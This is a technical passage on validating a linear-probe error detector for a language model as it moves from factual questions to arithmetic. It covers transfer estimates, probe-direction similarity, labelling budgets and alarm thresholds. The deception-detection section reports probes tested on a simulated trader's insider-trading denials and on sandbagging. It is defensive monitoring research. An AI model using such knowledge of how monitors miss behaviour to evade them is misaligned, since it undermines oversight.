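If 90% of the answers are correct and $A$ is 0.54, the estimated AUROC is $(0.54-0.45)/0.1=0.90$. Suppose instead that the probe carries no information about arithmetic errors, but all arithmetic answers score slightly higher than correct factual ones, so that $A$ is 0.55. The formula then gives an AUROC of 1.0 for a useless probe. When 10% of the answers are wrong, the formula multiplies any change in $A$ by ten, so a small shift in the scores of correct answers can make the estimate badly wrong.

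The company could also try fitting two overlapping bell curves to the arithmetic scores, one for right answers and one for wrong. If both curves have the same width and their centres are $d$ standard deviations apart, the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$. But the scores don't show which curve contains the wrong answers. If errors are known to be rare, the smaller curve is the natural candidate, though it might just as well contain all the unit conversions, right and wrong.

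### Test the estimators on the other task families

There seem to be no published tests of ATC or agreement-on-the-line on error detectors for language models. The closest evidence comes from the linear probes on CLIP, which classified images rather than judging another model's answers. The company can partly fill this gap by checking the estimators on its eight marked task families, as it would check the disagreement limit, and recording how far each estimate is from the true error.

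The pattern of misses matters more than their average. Suppose ATC comes within 4 points of the true error on each question-answering family but estimates an error of 17% on code, where the true error is 38%. The company should then distrust a low error estimate for arithmetic, which resembles code more than it resembles trivia.

The misses also give the estimate a margin of error. If they average zero across the eight families and have a standard deviation of 8 points, the prediction interval used for the AUROC forecast gives a margin of about 20 points. The company's estimate of 31% for arithmetic then becomes a range from 11% to 51%. The company could work out a narrower range without any estimator. If the probe flags 22% of the answers and 10% are wrong, the probe's error rate must lie between 12% and 32%.

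## Compare probe directions between tasks

Unlabelled word problems give the company only a rough estimate of its probe's accuracy. If it had some arithmetic answers marked right or wrong, it could train a second probe on them and check whether the two probes point in the same direction. One measure of the angle between probes very closely tracks how well a probe transfers between tasks, but calculating it requires the same labels the company could use to test its probe directly.

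### Why the ordinary cosine misleads

The usual measure of the angle between two weight vectors is the cosine:

$$\cos(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top w_B}{\lVert w_A\rVert\,\lVert w_B\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two probe vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It treats all dimensions of the activation equally, although activations barely vary along most of them. Ying and colleagues estimated that their data had fewer than 200 effective dimensions, out of 8,192 in Llama 3.3 70B. If activations don't vary along a direction, a probe's weight there adds the same amount to every score and can't affect the ranking, but the cosine still counts that weight in full.

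Suppose each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers. On the target task, the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second 0.1. Probe A has weights (1, 3) and probe B has weights (1, −3). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But the second number varies so little that the two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.83.

Probe weights also depend on which examples are in the training set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each of 150 probes five times on overlapping parts of its data. The cosine between the two least similar versions of a probe was typically 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the difference between the two classes' average activations. Weights and class averages differ partly because a probe may give weight to one dimension only to cancel noise in another.

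The ordinary cosine between probe directions was near zero for most of the dataset pairs that Ying and colleagues tested. It did not distinguish a probe trained on definitions, which transferred almost perfectly to empirical facts (AUROC 0.99), from one trained on sycophantic lies, which transferred poorly to definitions (0.60). Azizian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.59 between the cosine and transfer AUROC.

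Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, got a higher correlation, 0.86, by comparing differences between class averages instead of probe weights. They used six transfers among three datasets, but these gave only three distinct cosines because the cosine is the same in both directions. The cosines averaged about 0.12 between datasets, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA that covered different categories of question.

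Their small pilot on TruthfulQA is more worrying for an error detector. The direction learned from ready-made answers had a cosine of −0.095 with the direction learned from the model's own answers, and it scored an AUROC of 0.477 on those answers. So even within the same benchmark, a direction learned from ready-made answers may be useless for catching the model's own mistakes.

### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

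Ying and colleagues' remedy is to weight the comparison by how the target task's activations vary. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of those activations, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the target task, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the similarity is the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 0.83 in the two-number example. The company could calculate it by running both probes on the same arithmetic answers, without constructing the matrix.

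For each pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues compared a probe trained on the source dataset with one trained on the target. The Mahalanobis similarity between the two probes explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. If the AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.2, predictions based on the Mahalanobis similarity would typically be off by about 0.03, and those based on the cosine by about 0.13.

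In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (June 2026), Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte repeated the test on 24 datasets: ten on truthfulness, six on classifying gender and eight general language benchmarks. They used half of each target dataset to train the target probe and estimate the covariance, and the other half to measure the source probe's AUROC.

| Model and datasets | $R^2$, Mahalanobis | $R^2$, ordinary cosine |
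|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, gender | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general benchmarks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 |

At three other layers of the 70-billion-parameter model, the Mahalanobis $R^2$ was between 0.96 and 0.99. The correlations between dimensions are essential. Keeping only the variance of each dimension reduced $R^2$ on the general benchmarks from 0.94 to 0.002.

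### Why the relation is nearly a straight line

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte also explain the pattern. Suppose half of the target answers are wrong, and let $\delta$ be the average activation of the wrong answers minus that of the correct ones. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance within each class, averaged over the two classes. The signal-to-noise ratio of a source probe $w$ on the target task is

$$s=\frac{w^\top\delta}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_W w}}$$

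This is the gap between the average scores of wrong and correct answers, in units of the spread within a class.

The AUROC follows directly from $s$. Pick one wrong and one correct answer at random. If scores in each class follow a normal distribution, the difference between the two scores is also normal, with mean $w^\top\delta$ and variance $2\,w^\top\Sigma_W w$. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

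$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

For the similarity, take as the target probe the linear direction with the highest possible signal-to-noise ratio, $w^*=\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$, which statisticians call the Fisher direction. Write $z$ for its signal-to-noise ratio. The total covariance is the covariance within classes plus a part due to the gap between them, $\Sigma=\Sigma_W+\tfrac14\delta\delta^\top$. With $v=w^\top\Sigma_W w$, the three terms of the similarity are

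$$w^\top\Sigma w^*=s\sqrt v\left(1+\tfrac{z^2}{4}\right),\qquad w^\top\Sigma w=v\left(1+\tfrac{s^2}{4}\right),\qquad w^{*\top}\Sigma w^*=z^2\left(1+\tfrac{z^2}{4}\right)$$

Substituting them gives

$$\cos_\Sigma(w,w^*)=\frac{s}{z}\sqrt{\frac{1+z^2/4}{1+s^2/4}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}\quad\text{as } z\to\infty$$

AUROC and similarity are both S-shaped functions of $s$ that level off in much the same way, so plotting AUROC against similarity gives nearly a straight line, with a slope of $1/\sqrt\pi\approx0.564$ at the centre.

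| $s$ | AUROC | Similarity (large $z$) | 0.5 + 0.564 × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | −0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

A negative similarity therefore means a reversed ranking. The limit $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$ is also the correlation between the source probe's scores and the labels, coded as 1 for wrong and 0 for correct. When the target probe is nearly perfect, its scores are almost a copy of the labels, so comparing the source probe with either gives much the same result.

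### When the line breaks down

The first condition is that $\Sigma$ must be the total covariance. If the company used only the within-class covariance, the similarity would be exactly $s/z$, which doesn't level off as AUROC does. On the truthfulness data, this mistake lowered $R^2$ from 0.98 to 0.83.

The target probe must also be close to the Fisher direction. Logistic regression came close enough in these experiments, but the difference between class averages did not, and using it lowered $R^2$ to 0.79. That difference is therefore a worse reference for this measure, even though it is more stable than probe weights.

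The third requirement is that a linear probe can separate right and wrong answers very well on the target task. When $z$ is small, the slope of the line depends on $z$, rising from about 0.25 when $z$ is 1 to 0.40 when $z$ is 2. Each task still has its own nearly straight line, but a single line fits several tasks poorly, with an overall $R^2$ of 0.67 in simulations with $z$ between 0.1 and 2. This could easily matter for error detection, because a $z$ of 1 corresponds to a native AUROC of 0.76, and many native error probes score no higher.

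On the real datasets, $z$ was always above 20, but these values are probably inflated. A signal-to-noise ratio of 20 would mean essentially perfect separation, while an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a ratio of only 2.3. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte estimated $z$ from at most about 2,000 activations, each containing thousands of numbers, so the target probe could nearly reproduce its training labels by coincidence. The similarity would then nearly equal the source probe's correlation with those labels. This makes the high $R^2$ less surprising, because it may largely show that the source probe separates the two halves of a dataset about equally well.

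Finally, the two classes must be about equally common. If a share $\pi$ of the answers is wrong, $\pi(1-\pi)$ replaces the ¼ in the formula. If 10% of the answers are wrong and $z$ is large, a probe with an AUROC of 0.76 has a similarity of 0.29. The line for balanced classes would convert that similarity to an AUROC of 0.66, which is too low. The company could correct for this by giving the wrong and correct answers equal total weight when it calculates the covariance.

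The assumption of normal scores seems less of a concern. Most of the real score distributions were roughly normal, and the line still held in simulations with clearly non-normal distributions.

### What the comparison is good for

Estimating the covariance requires only unlabelled arithmetic answers, but training the target probe requires labelled ones. The company could use those labelled answers to measure its existing probe's AUROC directly, and it would probably need fewer of them, because measuring one fixed score is much easier than fitting thousands of weights. The similarity is therefore of little use for predicting whether the probe will work.

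Comparing probe directions can help explain a failure. If a native arithmetic probe works well on held-out problems but its direction has near-zero similarity to the factual probe's, the activations contain an error signal that the factual probe misses, and retraining on arithmetic answers should help. Ying and colleagues compared directions to examine why their probes did worse on sycophantic lies after assistant training. The directions for sycophancy and for other kinds of truth were less similar in the assistant models than in the original ones. In two Qwen models, the drop in similarity appeared only with a stronger weight penalty.

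The company could also use similarity to group tasks. It has marked answers from eight task families and from public word problems, so it can train a probe on each and calculate the similarity for every pair. It should treat families with similar probes as one group when it leaves out whole families or judges which ones arithmetic resembles. The similarity between two probes can depend on which task is the target, because the covariance comes from the target task. Unlike the ordinary cosine, this measure can therefore reflect transfer that works in only one direction.

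When choosing among source probes, the comparison mostly repeats what their AUROCs on the marked answers would show. It might be more useful where the company has no marked answers. Suppose the company trains a second probe on GSM8K and runs both probes on its own unlabelled word problems. A correlation near zero between their scores would suggest that at least one probe ranks these problems badly. A high correlation would be less informative, because both probes could rely on the same shortcut.

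### A target direction without labels

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest that future work could make the whole forecast label-free by finding the target direction without labels, and they name contrast-consistent search (CCS) as a candidate method. CCS takes pairs of contradictory statements, such as the same claim followed by "yes" and by "no", and looks for a direction that confidently classifies one as true and the other as false. They haven't tested the idea, and the evidence on CCS is discouraging.

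When Lee, Seo and Lim ran CCS on three hallucination datasets, its AUROC averaged 0.537, compared with 0.952 for a supervised probe. The difference between right and wrong answers accounted for less than 3% of the variance in the activations, so a method without labels, such as CCS, can easily find a direction that tracks something else. We would learn almost nothing about transfer from a probe's similarity to a direction that barely detects errors.

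In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what such methods find when something in the data stands out more than truth does. In one test, they paired correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems and altered one solution in each pair at random, by adding punctuation, changing the tense, or having a character in the prompt agree with it. None of the methods they tried, including CCS, worked reliably. They also note that CCS is designed for balanced data. The company's data is unbalanced, since 90% of its arithmetic answers are correct.

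CCS also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Canavan and colleagues chose the sign that gave the higher AUROC, which requires labels. Without labels, a similarity of 0.45 could equally be −0.45, and the forecast would be an AUROC of either 0.75 or 0.25. The company would again be unable to tell from unlabelled data which was right.

### Keep the components that transfer

Two tasks may share some usable structure even when their probes point in different directions. Ying and colleagues looked for shared structure by training a probe on all their domains, removing its direction from the activations and training again. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate on every domain. After they had removed several shared directions, probes trained on a single domain still worked on that domain, but their accuracy fell to near chance on the others. A probe trained on one task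 may therefore mix shared directions with ones specific to that task.

In an ICML workshop paper, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to keep only the parts that transfer. They trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on 231 responses from role-playing scenarios in which the model could lie. They tested the probes on reports from a simulated trader who had used inside information, on the trader's later denials, and on sandbagging.

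A probe trained on the full activations scored 0.706 on the reports, 0.874 on the denials and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then reduced the source activations to their top 100 principal components. Probes trained on the target data within those components scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the components still contained the necessary information.

A greedy search tested how well a source-trained probe could do. It started with no components and repeatedly added whichever one most improved AUROC on labelled target examples, while the weights always came from the source data. With 8 to 15 components, AUROC rose to 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. These scores show what is possible, but the search can't be used on an unlabelled task because it needs target labels.

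Simpler rules for choosing components didn't work reliably. The components that varied most did badly on the two harder targets, and those with the largest weights in the source probe transferred no better than the full activations. Even the components most useful to a probe trained on the target scored below chance on sandbagging when the weights came from the source data.

Yoo and Skapars then tried a method that needs no target data. For each component, they showed GPT-5-mini the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6. They kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs and trained a probe on those.

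| Target | Full activations | Components chosen by GPT-5-mini | Search using target labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

The denials were not very informative because the original probe already did well on them. One component that scored 6 separated denying or deflecting from giving details. One that scored 3 mostly separated talk of medical leave from talk of projects.

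The company could apply the same method to its factual answers to try to discard a component that separates famous people from obscure ones. But all these results come from one model and one small source dataset. Deception also often shows in the wording of a response, while a mistake in arithmetic may leave nothing in the text for a judge to recognise. The company should first check that the method raises AUROC on its left-out task families.

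### Weight source probes with 25 target questions

A few marked target questions make it possible to combine several source probes instead of relying on one. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (Li, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method for this called AdaST.

1. Write two paraphrases of every question, sample five answers to each of the three versions, and mark all 15 answers.
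2. For each question with both right and wrong answers, subtract the average activation of the wrong answers from that of the right ones. Find the principal components of these differences, and train a logistic regression on the answers within them. Do this separately for each source dataset and for the target questions.
3. Divide the target questions into three parts. Score each part with every source probe and with a target probe trained on the other two parts.
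4. Choose weights for the probes, none negative and adding up to 1, that best predict the marks from these scores.
5. Retrain the target probe on all the target questions and combine the probes using the chosen weights.

The final score for an activation $h$ is

$$f(h)=b+\sum_k a_k\,\psi_k(h)$$

where $\psi_k$ is the standardised score of probe $k$, $a_k$ its weight and $b$ a constant. The split in step 3 matters because the target probe would look too good on answers it had trained on and would receive too much weight. Since no weight can be negative, AdaST can ignore a source probe that ranks target answers backwards, but it can't reverse it.

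Li and colleagues tested AdaST on six question-answering datasets and five models, using each dataset in turn as the target and the other five as sources. They chose the layer using only source data. With 25 target questions, AdaST had an average AUROC of 0.810, compared with 0.742 for a probe trained only on those questions. With 50 questions, the averages were 0.817 and 0.773. As the number of target questions grew, AdaST gave the source probes less weight and its advantage shrank. With all the target training data, AdaST scored 0.861 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.860 for the target-only probe.

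The task in a second experiment was to predict whether individual steps in mathematical reasoning were correct, with seven branches of mathematics as the datasets. With 25 labelled examples from the target branch, the gain was 8.4 points. A separate model marked the steps, and only those it rated clearly good or clearly bad were kept, so the task was probably easier than judging ordinary steps.

Part of the gain is due to the weak target-only probe. SinkProbe, a detector that reads the model's attention patterns, averaged about 0.77 when trained on the same 25 questions. Using AdaST to combine SinkProbe detectors added only 1.6 points. The main comparison doesn't show how much the weights improve on a plain average of the source probes. Li and colleagues prove that a simplified version of AdaST predicts at least as well as the target probe alone once there is enough data, but the proof doesn't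 cover a sample as small as 25 questions.

Both experiments also used sources of the same broad type as the new task, and these helped in both question answering and mathematics. The company would do better to include probes trained on GSM8K and SVAMP among its sources than to rely on its factual probe.

The company should also plan to mark 375 answers, because each of the 25 questions produces 15. Checking the final number automatically would make most of that marking easy. A bigger difficulty is that all 15 answers may be correct on many of the problems, which would then add nothing to the differences in step 2. The company's model gets only 10% of word problems wrong, and those errors probably cluster in the harder ones. The company would also need to mark more problems to measure the combined probe, because it would have trained the probe on these 375 answers.

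## Label a sample from the new task and set the alarm threshold

If the company marks a few hundred arithmetic answers, it can find out whether its probe ranks them backwards, estimate the AUROC with a known margin of error, and choose a threshold that keeps false alarms below a stated rate. Unlabelled data left these questions open. The number of answers it must mark depends on which of these it needs and how often its model is wrong.

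### Draw the first answers at random

The company should gather word problems like those its users will send, run the model on them, and randomly pick which answers to mark. The error rate, AUROC and false-positive rate in the sample are then fair estimates for all such problems. If staff instead mark the answers that look suspicious, the sample will contain too many obvious mistakes, and a probe that catches only obvious mistakes will look better than it is.

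The answers also need to be independent. Ten answers to one problem, or to ten problems that differ only in their numbers, tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than ten unrelated answers. The same difficulty arises in medical studies when one patient contributes several lesions. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the usual formula may then underestimate the uncertainty of an AUROC. The simplest remedy is to draw problems at random and mark one answer to each.

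### How precisely a sample measures AUROC

The usual formula comes from Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. With $n_w$ wrong answers, $n_c$ correct answers and an AUROC of $A$, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_w-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_c-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_w\,n_c}}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the chance that two random wrong answers both outscore one random correct answer, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one wrong answer outscores two correct ones. Both depend on the shape of the score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that the shape makes little difference. They suggest the approximations

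$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Suppose the company measures an AUROC of 0.62 on 50 wrong and 50 correct answers. Then $Q_1$ is 0.449, $Q_2$ is 0.475 and $A^2$ is 0.384, so

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.236+49\times0.065+49\times0.090}{2500}}=0.056$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.51 to 0.73, so the probe could be almost useless or fairly good. With 200 of each, the interval narrows to 0.57–0.67. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many answers.

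A random sample won't contain equal numbers, because the company's model gets only 10% of word problems wrong.

| Answers marked | Wrong | Correct | 95% interval around 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 180 | 0.48–0.76 |
| 500 | 50 | 450 | 0.53–0.71 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 | 0.58–0.66 |

The wrong answers limit the precision. With 50 of them, even an unlimited supply of correct answers would leave an interval of 0.54–0.70.

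Two hundred random answers are therefore too few to distinguish a weak probe from a useless one, but enough to recognise a very high or very low AUROC. A measured AUROC of 0.90 would have an interval of about 0.81–0.99. For a measured AUROC of 0.28, like that of Ying and colleagues' reversed probes, the upper end of the interval would be only about 0.4.

The true-positive rate at a given threshold is less certain still. It is the proportion $p$ of the $n_w$ wrong answers that the probe catches, so its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_w}$, as *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* sets out. If the probe catches 85% of 20 wrong answers, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points.

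The AUROC formula seems to be a good approximation. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it on 40 datasets with a method that uses the full set of scores, and found close agreement. The two largest disagreements came from datasets with only 8 and 16 positive examples. Hanley and McNeil caution that a symmetric interval is inaccurate when the AUROC is close to 1.

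A detector's score is uncertain when the sample contains only a few errors. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested six error detectors on answers from four small language models. One detector, which compares several answers to the same question, scored 0.932 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but only 5 of the 200 answers were wrong. Cherif repeatedly resampled the data to get an interval of 0.883–0.976. Resampling reuses the same five errors, so it can't show how different another five might be. Hanley and McNeil's formula puts the lower end of the interval near 0.78.

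All five errors also came from one of the four models. On that model's answers alone, the detector scored 0.778, so part of the 0.932 probably came from telling the models apart.

### Mark extra answers with high scores

Once it has a random sample, the company may want to mark more of the answers that the probe scores highly, since errors should be more common there if the probe works. If it does, it has to correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each marked answer by one over its chance of selection.

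Suppose the company has 5,000 unmarked answers. It marks 200 of the 1,000 with the highest scores and 200 of the other 4,000.

| Group | Chance of selection | Weight | Wrong | Correct | Weighted wrong | Weighted correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 1 in 5 | 5 | 40 | 160 | 200 | 800 |
| Other 4,000 | 1 in 20 | 20 | 15 | 185 | 300 | 3,700 |

If the threshold lies between the two groups, the true-positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%, and the false-positive rate is 800 out of 4,500, or 18%. Without weights, the true-positive rate would appear to be 40 out of 55, or 73%, and the false-positive rate 46%.

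Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, set out two conditions for this kind of weighting. First, every answer must have some chance of selection. If the company marked only high-scoring answers, it would never find the errors its probe misses. Second, selection may depend only on things the company has recorded, such as the score, and not on a hunch about which answers are wrong.

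Extra sampling finds more errors but only slightly improves the estimate of the true-positive rate. The 400 marks in the example contain 55 errors, compared with about 40 in a random sample of the same size. But each error among the low scores counts as 20, so a few more or fewer of them would change the estimate considerably. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points, compared with 15 for the random sample. Extra sampling helps more if the company mainly wants to know what share of its alarms are genuine, or wants examples of errors to study.

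### When some of the marks are wrong

Errors in marking usually make a good probe look worse than it is. Suppose the company's automatic checker rejects every wrong answer but also 5% of the correct ones, perhaps because of rounding or units. If it marks 145 of 1,000 answers as wrong, 45 of those are actually correct. If those 45 have the same scores as other correct answers, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.85 will appear to have an AUROC of 0.74.

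In general, let $a$ be the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong, and $b$ the share of answers marked correct that are really wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated to the scores, then

$$A_{\text{measured}}-0.5=(a-b)(A_{\text{true}}-0.5)$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.69 and $b$ is 0. When errors are rare, even a careful checker can produce a low $a$, because it has so many correct answers that it could reject by mistake. Rare errors also make this easy to fix, since someone only has to recheck by hand the 145 answers that the checker rejected.

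The checker's mistakes are more dangerous when they depend on the probe's score. If the checker tends to reject long answers and the probe gives long answers high scores, they will agree because of length, and the measured AUROC will be too high.

### Combine human marks with automatic ones

A language model can mark thousands of answers for the price of a few human marks, but its marks alone give a biased estimate of the error rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how the bias depends on how often the model accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones. For example, if 10% of answers are wrong and the model catches 90% of them but also rejects 5% of correct answers, the measured error rate will be 13.5%.

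Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human marks to correct the automatic ones. The company has the judge mark every answer and a person mark a random few. The estimate, in the form given by Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, is

$$\hat\theta=\bar y_{\text{few}}+\lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{many}}-\bar f_{\text{few}}\right)$$

where $\bar y_{\text{few}}$ is the error rate according to the person, $\bar f_{\text{few}}$ is the judge's rate on the same answers, and $\bar f_{\text{many}}$ is the judge's rate on all the others. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the judge gets. The judge's bias affects both of its rates equally, so it cancels. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, however poor the judge.

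Suppose a person marks 400 answers and finds 10% wrong. The judge rejects 13.5% of those 400 and 14.5% of another 10,000, so the small sample apparently contained slightly fewer errors than usual. The best $\lambda$ for this judge is about 0.63, which gives an estimate of 10% + 0.63 × 1% = 10.6%. The margin of error is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the human marks alone. The same precision without the judge would take about 860 human marks.

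Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the number of human marks needed falls by a fraction of roughly $R^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones, provided there are many more automatic marks than human ones. For the judge in the example, $R^2$ is 0.56. If only 2% of answers were wrong, the same judge would have an $R^2$ of 0.23, because most of its rejections would then be mistakes. So the method saves the fewest human marks when errors are rare, which is when the company most needs help.

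A weak judge does little to reduce the number of human marks needed, whatever the error rate. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people about which of two chatbot responses was better only 68% of the time. If both choices were equally common and the judge was wrong equally often on each, using it would reduce the human marks needed by only about 13%. A judge should help more with arithmetic, because a strong model can solve the problem itself and compare the results.

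Very small samples are also a problem because the company has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same few human marks. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that this can make the estimate worse than using the human marks alone. For normally distributed data with $n$ human marks, the method helps only if the correlation between automatic and human marks exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. This threshold is only 0.05 with 400 marks, but rises to 0.24 with 20, perhaps for the unit-conversion problems. They also found that using the same marks for $\lambda$ and for the estimate tends to produce intervals that are too narrow. Splitting the marks in two avoids this, but with 20 marks it raises the required correlation to 0.35.

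Zou and colleagues extend the method to true-positive rates, false-positive rates and AUROC. The company would calculate the probe's AUROC from the human marks, then add a multiple of a correction. The correction is the probe's AUROC on all the judge's marks minus its AUROC on the judge's marks for the small sample. In large samples, the result is at least as precise as an estimate from the human marks alone. The company shouldn't use the probe's own verdicts in place of the judge's marks, because the probe would have a perfect AUROC on both sets and the correction would be zero.

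### The old threshold suits the old error rate

The company could keep the threshold it chose on factual questions, where half the answers were wrong. Cherif's benchmark includes a more extreme case. The small models got 93% of TruthfulQA questions wrong, 74% of Natural Questions and 2.5% of ARC-Challenge. For each detector, Cherif chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score on one dataset and applied it to the others. F1 combines the true-positive rate with precision, the share of alarms that are genuine. The table gives the averages over the six detectors, none of which reads activations. The last row gives the score for flagging every answer.

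| Threshold chosen on | F1 on ARC-Challenge (2.5% wrong) | F1 on Natural Questions (74% wrong) | F1 on TruthfulQA (93% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Flag every answer | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

When 93% of answers are wrong, a low threshold causes very few false alarms because there are few correct answers to flag. On ARC-Challenge, the same threshold causes so many false alarms that five errors are hard to pick out. The apparently good scores of 0.82 and 0.85 are no higher than flagging every answer would give.

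F1 exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it falls when errors become rare even if the detector behaves as before. For example, a probe that catches 85% of wrong answers and flags 15% of correct ones has an F1 of 0.91 when 93% of answers are wrong, and 99% of its alarms are genuine. When only 2.5% of answers are wrong, the same probe has an F1 of 0.22, and 13% of its alarms are genuine.

Cherif sensibly recommends choosing a threshold for each domain, but the evidence comes from models with at most 3 billion parameters, 50 questions per domain and automatic marking. Three of the six detectors ranked answers backwards or nearly at random until Cherif reversed their scores, which required marked answers.

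The company can avoid some of this trouble by choosing a false-positive rate instead of maximising F1 or accuracy. The false-positive rate at a given threshold depends only on the scores of correct answers, so it changes if those scores shift but not if the share of errors does. Cooney and colleagues' probe still ranked many new lies correctly, but with its old threshold it did little better than chance. The company should therefore set the threshold using correct answers to arithmetic problems.

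### Why a 5% limit takes at least 59 correct answers

Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that its probe will flag no more than 5% of correct arithmetic answers. The most cautious choice is to set the threshold at the highest score in a sample of correct answers and flag only new answers that score higher.

Let $t$ be the score that exactly 5% of all correct answers exceed. The company doesn't know $t$, but its false-positive rate will be above 5% only if its threshold is below $t$. That happens only if every answer in the sample scores below $t$. Each does so with probability 0.95, so with $m$ independent answers the chance is $0.95^m$. The company needs

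$$0.95^m\le0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}=58.4$$

The sample needs at least 59 correct answers. With 58, even the highest score has a 5.1% chance of being a bad threshold, so no score in the sample is high enough to certify. For a limit of 1%, the same calculation with 0.99 in place of 0.95 gives 298.1, so the minimum is 299. Gao (2026) states this rule for activation probes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* and shows that tied scores only make it more conservative.

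At an error rate of 10%, the company would have to mark about 66 random answers to expect 59 correct ones. On a task like TruthfulQA with Cherif's models, it would have to mark more than 800 to expect the same number.

The minimum gives a very cautious threshold. With more correct answers, the company can use a lower score, such as the $r$-th highest, as long as

$$P\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(m,0.05)\le r-1\big)\le0.05$$

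| Correct answers | Threshold for a 5% limit | Average false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest score | 1.7% |
| 100 | 2nd highest | 2.0% |
| 180 | 4th highest | 2.2% |
| 372 | 12th highest | 3.2% |

The last column is $r/(m+1)$. It is well below 5% because the threshold has to allow for an unlucky sample. A larger sample lets the company use more of its allowance, and so catch more errors.

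The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how many errors the probe catches. If its scores follow normal distributions of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.62 catches only about 11% of wrong answers at a false-positive rate of 5%. On 1,000 arithmetic answers, that means 11 correct alarms and 45 false ones. At a false-positive rate of 2.2%, the average for 180 correct answers, it would catch about 6%. Even if the probe worked as well as on the factual questions, it would catch about 67% of errors at 5% and 52% at 2.2%.

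If catching errors matters more, the company can instead set the threshold just below the lowest score among a sample of wrong answers. To be 95% confident of catching at least 90% of errors, it needs 29 wrong answers, or about 290 random answers. Han and colleagues give a procedure that provides this kind of guarantee for every class at once. For two classes and the same percentages, it needs at least 42 answers of each kind, or about 420 random answers. If a class has fewer, the procedure sets an infinite threshold for it. The guarantee still holds but is useless, because the detector can never rule that class out.

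These guarantees all require a random sample and a probe that the company finalized beforehand. If the company uses the marked answers to retrain or recombine its probes, it needs new marked answers to set the threshold.

### Count false alarms per task

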